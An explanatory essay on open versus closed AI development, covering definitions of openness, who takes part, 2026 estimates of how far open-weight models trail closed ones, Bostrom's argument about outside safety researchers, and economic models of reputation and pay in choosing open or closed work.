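# Who joins open and closed AI development, why, and whether it affects risk

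## What open and closed development mean, and who takes part

AI developers differ in how much of their work they release. In open development, an organisation releases its research, code, data or trained models for others to use. In closed development, the organisation keeps its methods and model private, and outsiders can at most use the finished product as a service. Much of the debate over this choice is about what people do with a model once they have it. A separate question is who builds AI. Someone who wants to publish, or who dislikes a few companies controlling the technology, may prefer an open project, while someone who wants the biggest computers or the highest salary may prefer a closed one. If people sort themselves like this, the two kinds of development could attract people with different motives, which could make the most capable systems safer or more dangerous. The sorting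 could also be slight, or have no effect on risk.

### Parts and degrees of openness

A developer can release any of its science, code, data and weights without releasing the rest. The science is the ideas and findings, usually published in papers. The code includes the programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it. The data is what the model learned from. The weights are the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. A developer can also open its process, letting outsiders watch and join in as the work happens, and publish its goals and plans. Debates about released models tend to overlook process and plans, but someone deciding whether to join a project probably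 cares a good deal about both.

People usually call a model "open" if its weights are available. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses this definition, so it counts as closed both models that only their developer can access and the models behind ChatGPT, which the public can use but not download. Developers who release weights vary in how much else they release, and how much is needed depends on the purpose. CSET notes that training data may help a researcher explain a model's outputs, but that replicating the model typically requires nearly all of its components and a record of how the developer made it.

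The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a stricter test for AI. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), a developer must release the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, all under open-source licences. Few prominent models meet this test. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of the data that the Initiative asks for. Fuller releases do exist, and the same publication opens with one from a Swiss public consortium, which released weights, data and training code together.

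Lambert (2026), who helped build one of the fully released models, points out in the lecture *Open Language Models* that many downloadable models carry licence conditions that no open-source licence would allow. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open both require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and pass a threshold of $20 million.

AI developers differ in how much they share. Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a service. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, but not the datasets or training software. A developer at Ant Group, another Chinese firm, told Linåker and colleagues that this omission was a reason for trying to reproduce the model in public. The non-profit institute Ai2 releases the weights, training data and code for its OLMo models. Nvidia's Nemotron falls between DeepSeek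 and OLMo, since Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all of it. The organisers of the Marin project call it an "open lab". They run the research on GitHub, a site for shared software work, where anyone can follow it from the first day, propose changes and review other people's code.

OLMo and Marin are quite different in who takes part, because an outsider can join Marin before the model exists, though the two may look alike to someone who only wants the files. Most open language models follow what Linåker and colleagues describe as a develop-then-release pattern, with little collaboration until the weights are released.

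### Who takes part

"Taking part" covers several roles. Funders and executives decide whether a model gets built and whether to release it. Core developers design and train it. Outside researchers study it, test it or contribute pieces such as datasets. Downstream developers modify a released model or build products on it, and users simply use the result. Releasing the weights helps downstream developers a lot but may not help someone who wants to be a core developer at all.

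Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects, which differ widely and are based in companies, research institutes, public bodies and volunteer communities. Meta trained its Llama models, and the AI platform company Hugging Face its SmolLM models, with minimal outside collaboration before release. The BigScience Workshop brought in more than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organisations to build a model named BLOOM. Even there, volunteers depended on Hugging Face to coordinate the work and on the French government to subsidise the supercomputer time. Work is also divided at SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation whose founders make the critical decisions about training. Its community, which has about 100 active members and some 3,500 observers, builds tools for collecting data and has supplied over 60,000 answers to surveys on toxic text.

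Downstream developers are far more numerous, though most collaborate only loosely. Hugging Face hosts almost two million models, and earlier research that Linåker and colleagues cite found that 1% of them account for 99% of downloads. People gather around a new model, use it intensely, then move on to the next one. They are more likely to ask for documentation or support than to improve the model. Many also use closed models, so "open" and "closed" developers at this level are to a great extent the same people. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and 50% used both.

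An organisation and its staff can want different things from the same project. SCB 10X, the venture and innovation arm of a Thai bank, builds an open family of Thai-language models named Typhoon. One employee told Linåker and colleagues that the main push came from the head of AI strategy, who wanted Thai people to have a useful model that understood the nuances of their language. A colleague said that many Thai companies would like to look like technology leaders, and that with a purely internal model "no one will know how good your model is". A bank that wants a reputation and an engineer who wants a good Thai model can both favour releasing the weights. Both accounts come from people on the project, so the evidence about the bank's own reasons is second-hand. Still, it would be a mistake to infer the motives of a firm's engineers from its release policy, which may rest on commercial calculations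 they had no part in.

### Three ways openness could matter

Openness could change who joins AI development. This would be a selection effect, meaning that two groups differ because different people chose to enter them. Lambert, for example, seems to have been drawn to building open models by both principle and career. He thinks openness helps safety and long-term innovation, and that sharing the benefits of AI widely feels right. He also says it was "a differentiated career path", since he was not an AI insider when he started. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made selection part of an argument about openness in 2017.

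Openness could also have an incentive effect, meaning that it changes how the same people behave by altering their rewards or constraints. An engineer who knows that strangers will read her code may document it more carefully. If she worked at a company whose income depends on secrecy, she might keep quiet about a flaw she would otherwise have published.

Openness can also let more people modify models, whatever anyone's motives. SpeakLeash built its Polish models on weights released by the French company Mistral, without its members needing to work there. The same access helps people who want to remove a model's safety features, and CSET stresses that a developer cannot effectively contain a model after releasing it. These effects can occur even if the core developers of open and closed models do not differ at all.

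A simple comparison of the two groups mixes these things up. Take an invented example, in which 60% of developers on open projects say they would delay a release over a safety concern, against 40% on closed projects. Write Y(open) for what a person would do when working openly, Y(closed) for what the same person would do in a closed laboratory, and E for the average over a group. The gap of 20 percentage points is then the sum of two parts:

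- Incentive effect = E[Y(open) | chose open] − E[Y(closed) | chose open]
- Selection effect = E[Y(closed) | chose open] − E[Y(closed) | chose closed]

The survey provides the 60% and the 40%, but not E[Y(closed) | chose open], what the open developers would have done in a closed laboratory. If that figure is 60%, the whole gap is due to selection; if it is 40%, the whole gap is due to incentives. If it is 30%, the people who chose open work are the less cautious ones, but their surroundings more than make up for it.

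If incentives explain the whole gap, a closed laboratory that opened up could expect its current staff to become more cautious. If selection explains all of it, any change would have to come from people hired later, because the current staff would carry on as before.

Averages also don't account for group size. Suppose 2% of the 100 people with access to a closed model would use it recklessly, compared with 1% of the 1,000 people with access to an open one. The open group would be more responsible on average but would contain ten reckless people, while the closed group would contain two.

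Real groups also differ in pay, employer, country and computing power, and any one of these alone could produce a gap between them. To separate the effects, researchers need to observe the same people under changed conditions or vary the conditions at random. They can rarely do either inside a frontier laboratory, an organisation that trains models among the most capable of their time.

### Open and closed models in late 2026

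The best publicly available models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared leading models on 3 December 2026 using a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 368. The best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337, and the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, with 323.

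Raschka converted these scores into a time lag by finding when a public closed model had first reached the same level. That was 93 days earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days earlier for Ergo. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open release, so it is also useful to know the lag at release, which was 64 days for Kimi and 175 for Ergo. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached those scores even earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lag is greater.

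Other estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about three to eight months. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for cyber capabilities alone, based on comparing the best open-weight model on those tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in tests of April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That result is for one model on CAISI's own tests, whereas Epoch averages over the best open models of the period.

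The highest figure given for the gap, nine months, is a forecast and deserves some caution. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow that large as the United States tightens controls on chips and American companies make it harder to train new models on their models' outputs. The article supports this partly with Epoch's cyber result, which it presents as a gap in general intelligence. It also gives current scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's main index. On 1 September, Mozilla put the best open model only three points behind the leader on an earlier version of that index. New American models account for some of the change, but Artificial Analysis also revised its tests in between, and Chinese models do worse on some of the additions. Overall, the evidence seems to fit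 a lag of three or four months on general tests and a longer one on some skills.

Chinese companies develop most of the leading open models. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many different models. The Chinese developers are substantial businesses. Z.ai, for example, was founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, and CAISI put its market value at $65 billion in July 2026, six months after it listed its shares in Hong Kong. Comparing staff at the leading open and closed laboratories would therefore largely mean comparing China with the United States.

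Several firms develop both open and closed models. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's main GPT models as available only through a service, but lists gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, as open-weight. Google keeps its Gemini models closed and releases the Gemma family. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models but withheld others, including the large version of Qwen 4. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Ergo trailed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in one of Amazon's own coding tests. In Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026), an Amazon vice president gave a commercial reason for the release, saying that no American company of Amazon's reputation was offering such a model.

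Meta has moved between open and closed development. After years of releasing Llama's weights, it launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model. It offered the programming interface, which lets other companies' software call the model, only to selected partners in a private preview (Fortune, 2026). In August it released the weights of a smaller family, Muse Glimmer, and Fortune (2026) reported that it planned to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well. A researcher who joined Meta in 2024 to work on open models could have been working on a closed one two years later without changing jobs.

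## Bostrom's argument that openness changes who takes part

In 2017 Bostrom published *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which examines whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more of their work. He knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly. His main worry is a race in which everyone has the same algorithms and the leading developers may be so close together that none can pause for safety work without falling behind. He discusses who takes part in two shorter passages. In one, under the heading "Outside participants more altruistic?", he considers whether openness brings in people who care more about safety. In the other, he considers whether openness changes which groups could be first to build extremely advanced AI.

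Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas, continuously and as soon as practicable. His list of things a developer can open also includes data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but not trained weights. In today's terms, his open developer is closer to the Marin project, whose organisers work in public from the first day, than to a company that trains a model in private and posts the weights afterwards.

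### Why outsiders might do more safety work

The argument about altruism takes up two short paragraphs, and Bostrom introduces it with the words "one could argue". It has five steps:

1. Safety is a public good. If advanced AI does what its designers intend, everyone benefits, including people who paid nothing towards it.
2. People inside an AI developer probably have stronger non-altruistic reasons to work on performance than outsiders have.
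3. Outside researchers and their funders are therefore likely to put a larger part of their effort into safety than the insiders would.
4. Openness lets these outsiders contribute.
5. So openness raises the fraction of all AI work that goes into safety, and makes it likelier that someone solves the "control problem" in time. This is his name for the problem of designing AI systems that do what their designers intend.

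Bostrom's argument depends on a difference between outsiders and insiders, not between the staff of open and closed laboratories. Suppose two laboratories hire from the same pool, pay the same, and each put 10% of their researchers on safety, but only one publishes its code. The argument still applies in full to that laboratory, because it requires only that a university researcher who downloads the code be more likely to work on safety than the people who wrote it.

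Bostrom says little about whether open laboratories hire more altruistic people. His remarks suggest that able young researchers join them for a different reason, because they like to publish and show off their skill. A laboratory that wants to hire them therefore has a self-interested reason to be open.

One objection to the public-good step is that whoever sells a model gets some of the benefit of making it safe. *Superintelligence 28*, a forum post from a discussion of an earlier book by Bostrom, lists several reasons AI firms might invest heavily in safety out of self-interest. Customers might reward ethical companies, and work on near-term safety problems might pay for itself. If the field moves towards AI that works closely with people over long periods, safety and capability might even support each other.

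This seems right for some kinds of safety work. A company whose coding assistant deletes customers' files will lose those customers, so it has a reason to fix the problem without altruists urging it to. It has much less to gain from research on preventing a catastrophe that would harm everyone, since it would pay for all of the research and share the benefit with its rivals. So the public-good step is most convincing for the largest risks, which are the ones Bostrom has in mind.

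Bostrom qualifies the step about insiders' motives with "probably" and offers no evidence for it. It's plausible that someone with a salary and shares in an AI company has more reason to improve the product than an outsider does. But outsiders have interests too, since an academic needs publications and a start-up that builds on a released model needs customers.

Just before this passage, Bostrom gives another reason to let outsiders in, one that doesn't depend on their motives. Secrecy stops outside experts from improving both a system's performance and its safety. He suggests that safety could gain more from letting them in, because developers get frequent feedback on how capable their system is and can more easily fool themselves about how safe it is. Outsiders may correct that bias even if they aren't altruistic. A rival who wants to embarrass the developer could do it, as could someone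 looking for flaws in the hope of a reward. Evidence that outsiders find safety problems is therefore weak evidence that they have better motives than the staff.

### When outsiders dilute a careful group

Bostrom notes that openness might have the opposite effect on a group that is exceptionally altruistic and safety-oriented. If such a group opened up, less conscientious people could join and dilute its focus on public goods.

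Some invented numbers show when this happens. Take a laboratory with N researchers, of whom a fraction s work on safety, and suppose that M outsiders join, of whom a fraction o work on safety. The combined share is then

(N × s + M × o) / (N + M)

This is a weighted average of s and o, so it always lies between them. The share rises if the outsiders' fraction is higher than the laboratory's own, and falls if it is lower. The number of outsiders affects only how far it moves. In each of these cases the laboratory has 100 researchers and 50 outsiders join:

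| Staff on safety | Outsiders on safety | Total on safety | Total on other work | Safety share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 30% (15 of 50) | 25 | 125 | 10% to 16.7% |
| 40 of 100 | 30% (15 of 50) | 55 | 95 | 40% to 36.7% |
| 10 of 100 | 5% (2.5 of 50) | 12.5 | 137.5 | 10% to 8.3% |

The same 50 outsiders raise the safety share at a laboratory that starts from 10% and lower it at one that starts from 40%. But even an ordinary laboratory can be diluted. The one in the last row has only a tenth of its staff on safety, and its share still falls because the people who join care about safety even less.

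Bostrom raises this possibility in a footnote. He writes that people may contribute to open projects for reasons other than altruism, and that those reasons could favour performance work, which might be more fun or a better way to show skill. This seems to be a more serious problem for the argument than the reversal in his main text. The reversal affects only unusually careful groups, but the last row could be the normal case if most contributors come for fun or reputation.

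In another footnote he warns that most groups are likely to see themselves as unusually altruistic and careful about safety, even when they aren't, so the dilution argument could "easily support rationalizations". A company that wants to keep its methods secret for commercial reasons can tell itself that it is keeping careless people out. A check that follows from the arithmetic, and depends less on self-image, is to compare how many of the company's staff work on safety with what outsiders do with models that are already open. It's an imperfect check, because a company can label ordinary product work as safety work.

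The table also leaves out where the outsiders came from. If all 50 were already working on AI elsewhere, with the same split between safety and other work, the first laboratory's share would still rise to 16.7%, but the share across the whole field wouldn't change. Bostrom's conclusion is about the share across the whole field, which openness can raise only by drawing in people who would otherwise not have worked on AI, or by letting people already in the field do safety work that they couldn't do before.

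### Whether the share or the amount of safety work matters

When outsiders join the laboratory that starts with 40% of its people working on safety, that share falls because the number of people working on safety grows from 40 to 55 while the number doing other work grows from 60 to 95. Whether this makes things better or worse depends on what determines when advanced AI arrives.

Suppose that advanced AI arrives once people have done 600 person-years of work on performance. Before the outsiders join, 60 people take ten years to do this, while 40 safety researchers do 400 person-years of work. After the outsiders join, 95 people take about 6.3 years, and the 55 safety researchers do only about 347 person-years in that time. The larger group does more safety work each year but has done less in total when advanced AI arrives, because in this case the total depends on the share of people who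 work on safety, which is now smaller.

Now suppose advanced AI arrives in ten years whatever the researchers do, because it depends on bigger data centres. By then the original group would have done 400 person-years of safety work and the enlarged group 550. The outsiders would help by adding 150 person-years, even though they lower the share of work devoted to safety.

Bostrom mostly has the first case in mind. He worries that openness could speed up performance work more than safety work, since safety researchers are likely to share their results anyway and safety work may be harder to divide among scattered contributors. He also thinks the safety field was probably growing faster than the rest of AI when he wrote, so a delay might let the safety share rise. But he expects a little more openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development. If so, the arrival date would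 barely change, and the amount of safety work would matter more than his emphasis on the fraction suggests.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which safety knowledge accumulates, and each addition lowers the danger of every later AI system by the same proportion. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at each later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. In the model, three competing laboratories devote 5% of their computing power to safety and race through the final stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every laboratory raised that share to 25%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. If instead they all kept to a common limit on the speed of research, the final stretch would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%.

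So in this model a fivefold rise in the safety share does much less than extra time. That follows partly from what Gan assumes about safety research. Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns, so spending five times as much speeds up learning by only about 62%. The 75% comes from another group's scenario, and Gan presents the numbers as illustrations rather than estimates. The useful point for Bostrom's argument is that neither the share nor the headcount settles the matter, because the same safety team learns more if it has longer to work. (Gan also finds that laboratories would slow down if they all published their findings at once, which is contrary to Bostrom's worry about racing.)

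### Which groups could get there first

Bostrom also claims that openness changes who has a realistic chance of building the first extremely advanced AI. Completely closed development strongly favours large groups, because each group has to make all the necessary discoveries by itself. When development is open, a group may only need to add the last idea to those everyone already shares.

He illustrates this in a footnote. Suppose that building the AI takes k key ideas, and that each researcher comes up with any particular one of them at a rate of r per year. The chance that someone working alone for y years has a given idea is

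p = 1 − e^(−ry)

For a team of n people it is

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

The ideas arrive independently, so the chance of having all k of them is p^k for the lone researcher and q^k for the team. The team is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

If the rate is 0.1 ideas per researcher-year and everyone has one year, a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding a single missing idea. A team of ten has a 63.2% chance, so it is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed. If three ideas are missing, the lone researcher's chance drops to less than 0.1% and the team's drops to about 25%, which makes the team about 293 times as likely to succeed. If other people then publish two of the three ideas, the team's advantage falls back to 6.6 times.

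The effect is larger when there are many small competitors. Suppose the team of ten is competing with 100 people who each work alone and keep their results to themselves. If three ideas are missing, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of the 100 finds all three within the year, compared with 25% for the team. If only one idea is missing, at least one of them will almost certainly find it within the year, and the odds are ten to one that one of them does so before the team. Each person working alone still has little chance of winning, but nobody can say in advance which of them will win or how careful that person will be.

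Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. It treats all the ideas as equally hard and leaves out computing power. He therefore limits the conclusion about small groups to a world with a "hardware overhang", where the computers are already good enough and only a final algorithm is missing.

If computing power is scarce, Bostrom expects openness to have the opposite effect. Once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and perhaps data. Money can buy computing power, and governments can control it to some extent. Openness would then give more influence to those who were rich and powerful before advanced AI arrived.

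Bostrom thinks this effect of openness should appeal to people who would rather leave advanced AI to existing governments, elites and ordinary citizens than to whichever laboratory happens to make a breakthrough. In his view, a single company or small group is more likely to stumble on a critical algorithm than to obtain most of the world's computing power. He leaves openness's overall effect undecided, because it was unclear in 2017 whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck.

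### How the claims fit current AI development

So far, hardware seems to have been the tighter constraint at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of computing power, improvements shared across the field, techniques particular to one developer, and features of individual models. Among the best models, computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance. The computing power used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in computing power.

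Developers' own techniques mattered more for smaller models, where some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others. A small group with clever methods can therefore compete below the frontier, but it would struggle to take the lead.

This study is limited evidence about openness, because an idea that every developer uses can't explain why one model beats another, however important the idea is. The result fits Bostrom's prediction for a field where most algorithms are common knowledge, but it doesn't show who would lead if everyone kept their algorithms secret. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which do extra computation while they answer. When they added ten of these models, computing power became somewhat less important for progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. They also relied on outside estimates of the computing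 power behind several closed models, but they got similar results when they dropped those estimates.

The key-ideas model is right that a few ideas can matter far more than the rest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade. Most of the changes individually improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. By their reconstruction, two innovations account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. These are the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and "Chinchilla" scaling, a rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data.

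But these ideas were more useful to people with more computing power. In the experiments, the older design needed about 8 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gap was about 77 times at the scale of training common in 2017. Someone working alone who had thought of the Transformer would have gained much less from it than a company that could train large models. Researchers at Google and DeepMind developed and published these two innovations. The estimates for large models are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Some future idea might also work on modest hardware, which would favour small groups.

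How much shared algorithms would favour existing powers depends on who has the computing power. Bostrom described it as "fairly widely distributed". Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with around 25% of all AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Ownership is considerably more concentrated than Bostrom's phrase suggests, though no single company owns most of it.

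The owners of AI chips are also different from the users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI probably used more computing power than any other frontier laboratory in December 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses around 10–15% of the world's supply, and that the five best-resourced laboratories together probably use less than half.

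The rental market supports Bostrom's point that money can buy computing power. But someone still has to pay for the chips, so it's doubtful that publishing algorithms would give ordinary citizens much influence. Epoch AI's figures for laboratories don't cover the Chinese companies that build most of the leading open models, so they don't show how much computing power it takes to stay a few months behind the frontier.

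The claim about altruistic outsiders is harder to check, partly because most open projects give outsiders little to do before release, as Linåker and colleagues found. The volunteers at SpeakLeash in Poland give Bostrom's claim more support, since their survey answers on toxic text are arguably safety work, but their tools for collecting training data help performance. A proper test would measure how staff and outsiders working on the same model divide their time between safety and performance, and find out what the outsiders would have done without access to it.

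### Responses and partial openness

Outsiders who dislike a careful laboratory's priorities can use what it publishes to start a rival instead of joining it. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a forum post that cites Bostrom's paper, makes this objection to OpenAI's early practice of sharing its results. DeepMind and OpenAI had both put at least some resources into safety research, but unknown groups that built on OpenAI's published work might not. Safety work could then be diluted across the whole field, with a smaller share of all AI workers on safety, even if OpenAI kept the same staff and the same share of them on safety.

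Scott Alexander made a related argument before Bostrom's paper, in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* He imagines a race between a careful Dr. Good and a Dr. Amoral, who is faster because he skips the testing. Dr. Good can win only if the smartest researchers realise what is at stake and join her team. Openness removes this advantage, because Dr. Amoral can use her team's discoveries while she is still testing. Alexander and Bostrom both think that people's motives matter, but they disagree about the effect of openness. In Bostrom's passage, openness lets altruistic people contribute from outside. Alexander thinks they do the most good by gathering in one leading laboratory, and that openness lets competitors catch up with it.

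Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, responded to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper by arguing for a compromise, because complete secrecy and complete openness both seem "really bad" to her. Following Bostrom, she separates strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, from technical information, such as papers, data and code. She considers papers and data less dangerous to share than code, since it's hard to reconstruct a working system from them. She also suggests that a developer could publish the code that defines an AI's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. She doesn't discuss whether outsiders are more altruistic.

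Later papers have used Bostrom's paper in a similar way. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) cites it alongside Krakovna for the view that, as AI becomes more capable, developers will need to decide what to open and what to keep closed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it in a discussion of races to the bottom, which regulation can sometimes control within a country but not easily between countries.

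Bostrom recommends partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. If the laboratory with 40 of its 100 researchers on safety admitted the 15 outsiders who want to work on safety but not the other 35, it would have 55 of 115 people on safety. The amount of safety work would rise, and so would its share, from 40% to 47.8%. Keeping the other 35 out would be hard, because the details that help someone find a flaw in a system may also help someone else build a better system. Bostrom therefore supports outside safety research only where a developer can arrange it without disclosing too much sensitive information.

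## Economic models of who chooses open or closed work

Bostrom's argument about outsiders depends on why they contribute, and altruism is only one possible reason. In the early 2000s, economists tried to explain why thousands of programmers were writing software such as the Linux operating system and giving it away. Their explanation was largely that programmers gained a reputation from this work. Other economic models deal with pay and with workers who share their employer's purpose. None of these models is about AI, but all are relevant to a researcher choosing between an open laboratory and a closed one.

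### Giving work away to build a reputation

Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why skilled programmers would contribute unpaid to a public good. They doubted that altruism explained much of it, because many beneficiaries were wealthy people or large companies, and it wasn't clear why programmers should be more altruistic than people in other industries.

In their account, a programmer joins a project if her net benefit is positive:

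net benefit = (benefit now − cost now) + (later benefit − later cost)

The main cost is time that she could have spent on paid work or on finishing a degree. The benefits now include fixing a bug that was causing trouble at her job, and having fun. Later she may get job offers, money from investors or the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole group these later rewards together as the "signalling incentive", because she earns all of them by showing what she can do. Economic theory predicts that this incentive is stronger when:

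- the people she wants to impress can see her work
- her effort makes a large difference to the result
- the result reveals a lot about her talent.

Open-source work shows contributors' work and talent more clearly than closed work does. Outsiders can read the code, see who wrote it, and judge whether the problem was hard and the solution clever. Contributors also work without a boss, so their results reflect their own decisions. Outsiders can't read a company's private code or easily check who wrote which part. But the company can pay a salary out of what the product earns.

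A small invented example shows how much visibility can matter. Employers start with an average estimate of a newcomer's ability, then see her performance, which also depends on luck and on her colleagues. They should revise their estimate by a fraction of the difference between what they saw and what they expected:

fraction = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

Suppose ability among newcomers has a variance of 1. If the noise in a newcomer's observed performance on an open project also has a variance of 1, employers attribute 1/2 of each extra point of performance to her ability. At a closed company, where outsiders can't separate her work from her team's, the noise might have a variance of 9, and employers would attribute only 1/10. If employers pay $20,000 a year more for each point of estimated ability, an extra point of performance raises her later pay by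 $10,000 a year after open work but only $2,000 after closed work.

So everyone has more reason to work hard in the open, which is an incentive effect. There is also a selection effect, because the gain from open work depends on ability. A newcomer who is two points better than employers expect can expect to earn an extra $20,000 a year after open work and an extra $4,000 after closed work. A newcomer of average ability can expect no gain from being visible, and one of below-average ability does better in closed work.

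Employers already know roughly how good an established researcher is. If the variance for her is only 1/4, the fraction on an open project falls to 1/5, and an extra point of performance earns her $4,000 instead of $10,000. The same logic underlies Bostrom's point that a laboratory may open up just to recruit able young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their skill. He adds that the laboratory would have to give up secrecy but not necessarily patents.

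The argument is weaker if a closed laboratory is known to be very selective, because being hired there signals talent. It is also weaker if the open laboratory releases only the weights of a privately trained model, which show what the team achieved but not who did which part. A junior engineer might build more of a reputation at a closed laboratory that publishes papers under its researchers' names, or on a project like Marin, where anyone can look up her contributions.

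Signalling also affects which tasks people choose. Lerner and Tirole expect contributors to prefer work that other programmers will notice, such as work on operating systems and programming languages, over providing technical support or designing easy-to-use interfaces. In AI, someone who wants a reputation might therefore do striking safety work, such as finding a new way to break a model's safeguards, and avoid routine monitoring and documentation.

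Lerner and Tirole drew on four case histories: Linux, the Apache web server, the Perl programming language and the email program Sendmail. They acknowledge that all four were successes, so the cases can't show how often people contribute in the hope of a reward that never comes. In three of the four, the founder began by trying to solve a problem he had met at work. Lerner and Tirole doubted that open-source methods would transfer easily to industries where each component needs a large team and a lot of capital. Training a leading language model needs both, so their account probably fits the people who modify released models better than those who train them.

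### What happens as the pay gap grows

Reputation is one of several reasons to prefer open work, and a simple model of job choice combines them all into one number. Let v be the amount of yearly pay a worker would give up in order to work openly, and let g be the amount by which the closed job pays more. She takes the open job if

v > g

Someone who thinks it dangerous to release models would have a negative v, and would want extra pay to work openly. In the following invented example, six researchers each have an offer from an open laboratory and a closed one:

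| Researcher | Main reason for valuing openness | v, per year | Choice if g = $20,000 | Choice if g = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Wants everyone to have access to AI | $1.5 million | Open | Open |
| Ben | Thinks outside scrutiny makes AI safer | $300,000 | Open | Closed |
| Chloe | Wants publications for her next job | $80,000 | Open | Closed |
| Dev | Wants recognition from his peers | $50,000 | Open | Closed |
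| Emil | Finds open work slightly more fun | $10,000 | Closed | Closed |
| Fay | Doesn't mind either way | $0 | Closed | Closed |

At the small gap, four of the six people work openly, two for a cause and two for their reputation. At the large gap, only Ana still does. The open group is smaller and more idealistic, but it has lost Ben, who cares about safety. He now works at the closed laboratory, where one person in five believes in a cause, compared with none before. The share of cause-driven people has risen in both groups, although nobody's values have changed. If a survey found that open developers had become more idealistic, the reason might only be that the others had left.

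The result depends on people with a cause having the highest v. *The Price of Silence*, a study of how scientists trade publishing against pay, offers some support for this. Scientists who valued publishing as a way to advance knowledge needed more extra pay to give it up than those who valued it mainly for its use in the job market, presumably because money is a better substitute for a career benefit. People also seem to differ a lot in v. In *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, Sauermann and Roach surveyed 1,400 life scientists who were about to enter the job market and found large differences in the price they put on being able to publish.

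But people can be strongly committed to openness without being cautious. Ana might want everyone to have access to AI because she thinks it will help poor countries, or because she objects to any limits on what people do with it. She would turn down the million dollars in either case.

The example also leaves out people who have no offer from a closed laboratory. Lerner and Tirole describe open-source work as a "port of entry" for people who want to be noticed. Suppose Gus is unknown, and a year of open work would raise his chance of getting a closed job by five percentage points. If the closed job pays $20,000 more, that year of open work is worth $1,000 to him for each year the job would last. If it pays $1 million more, the figure is $50,000. A very large pay gap therefore draws established reputation-seekers out of open work but gives unknown ones more reason to enter it. With Gus included,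 the open group is half idealist and half careerist when the gap is large.

The pay gap between open and closed laboratories is a poor guide to how much workers value openness, because it depends on the hire who values openness least. Suppose open laboratories want to hire exactly four of the six researchers. The fourth is Dev, who will give up at most $50,000, so the laboratories can pay only that much less than closed ones, even though Ana would have accepted a discount thirty times as large.

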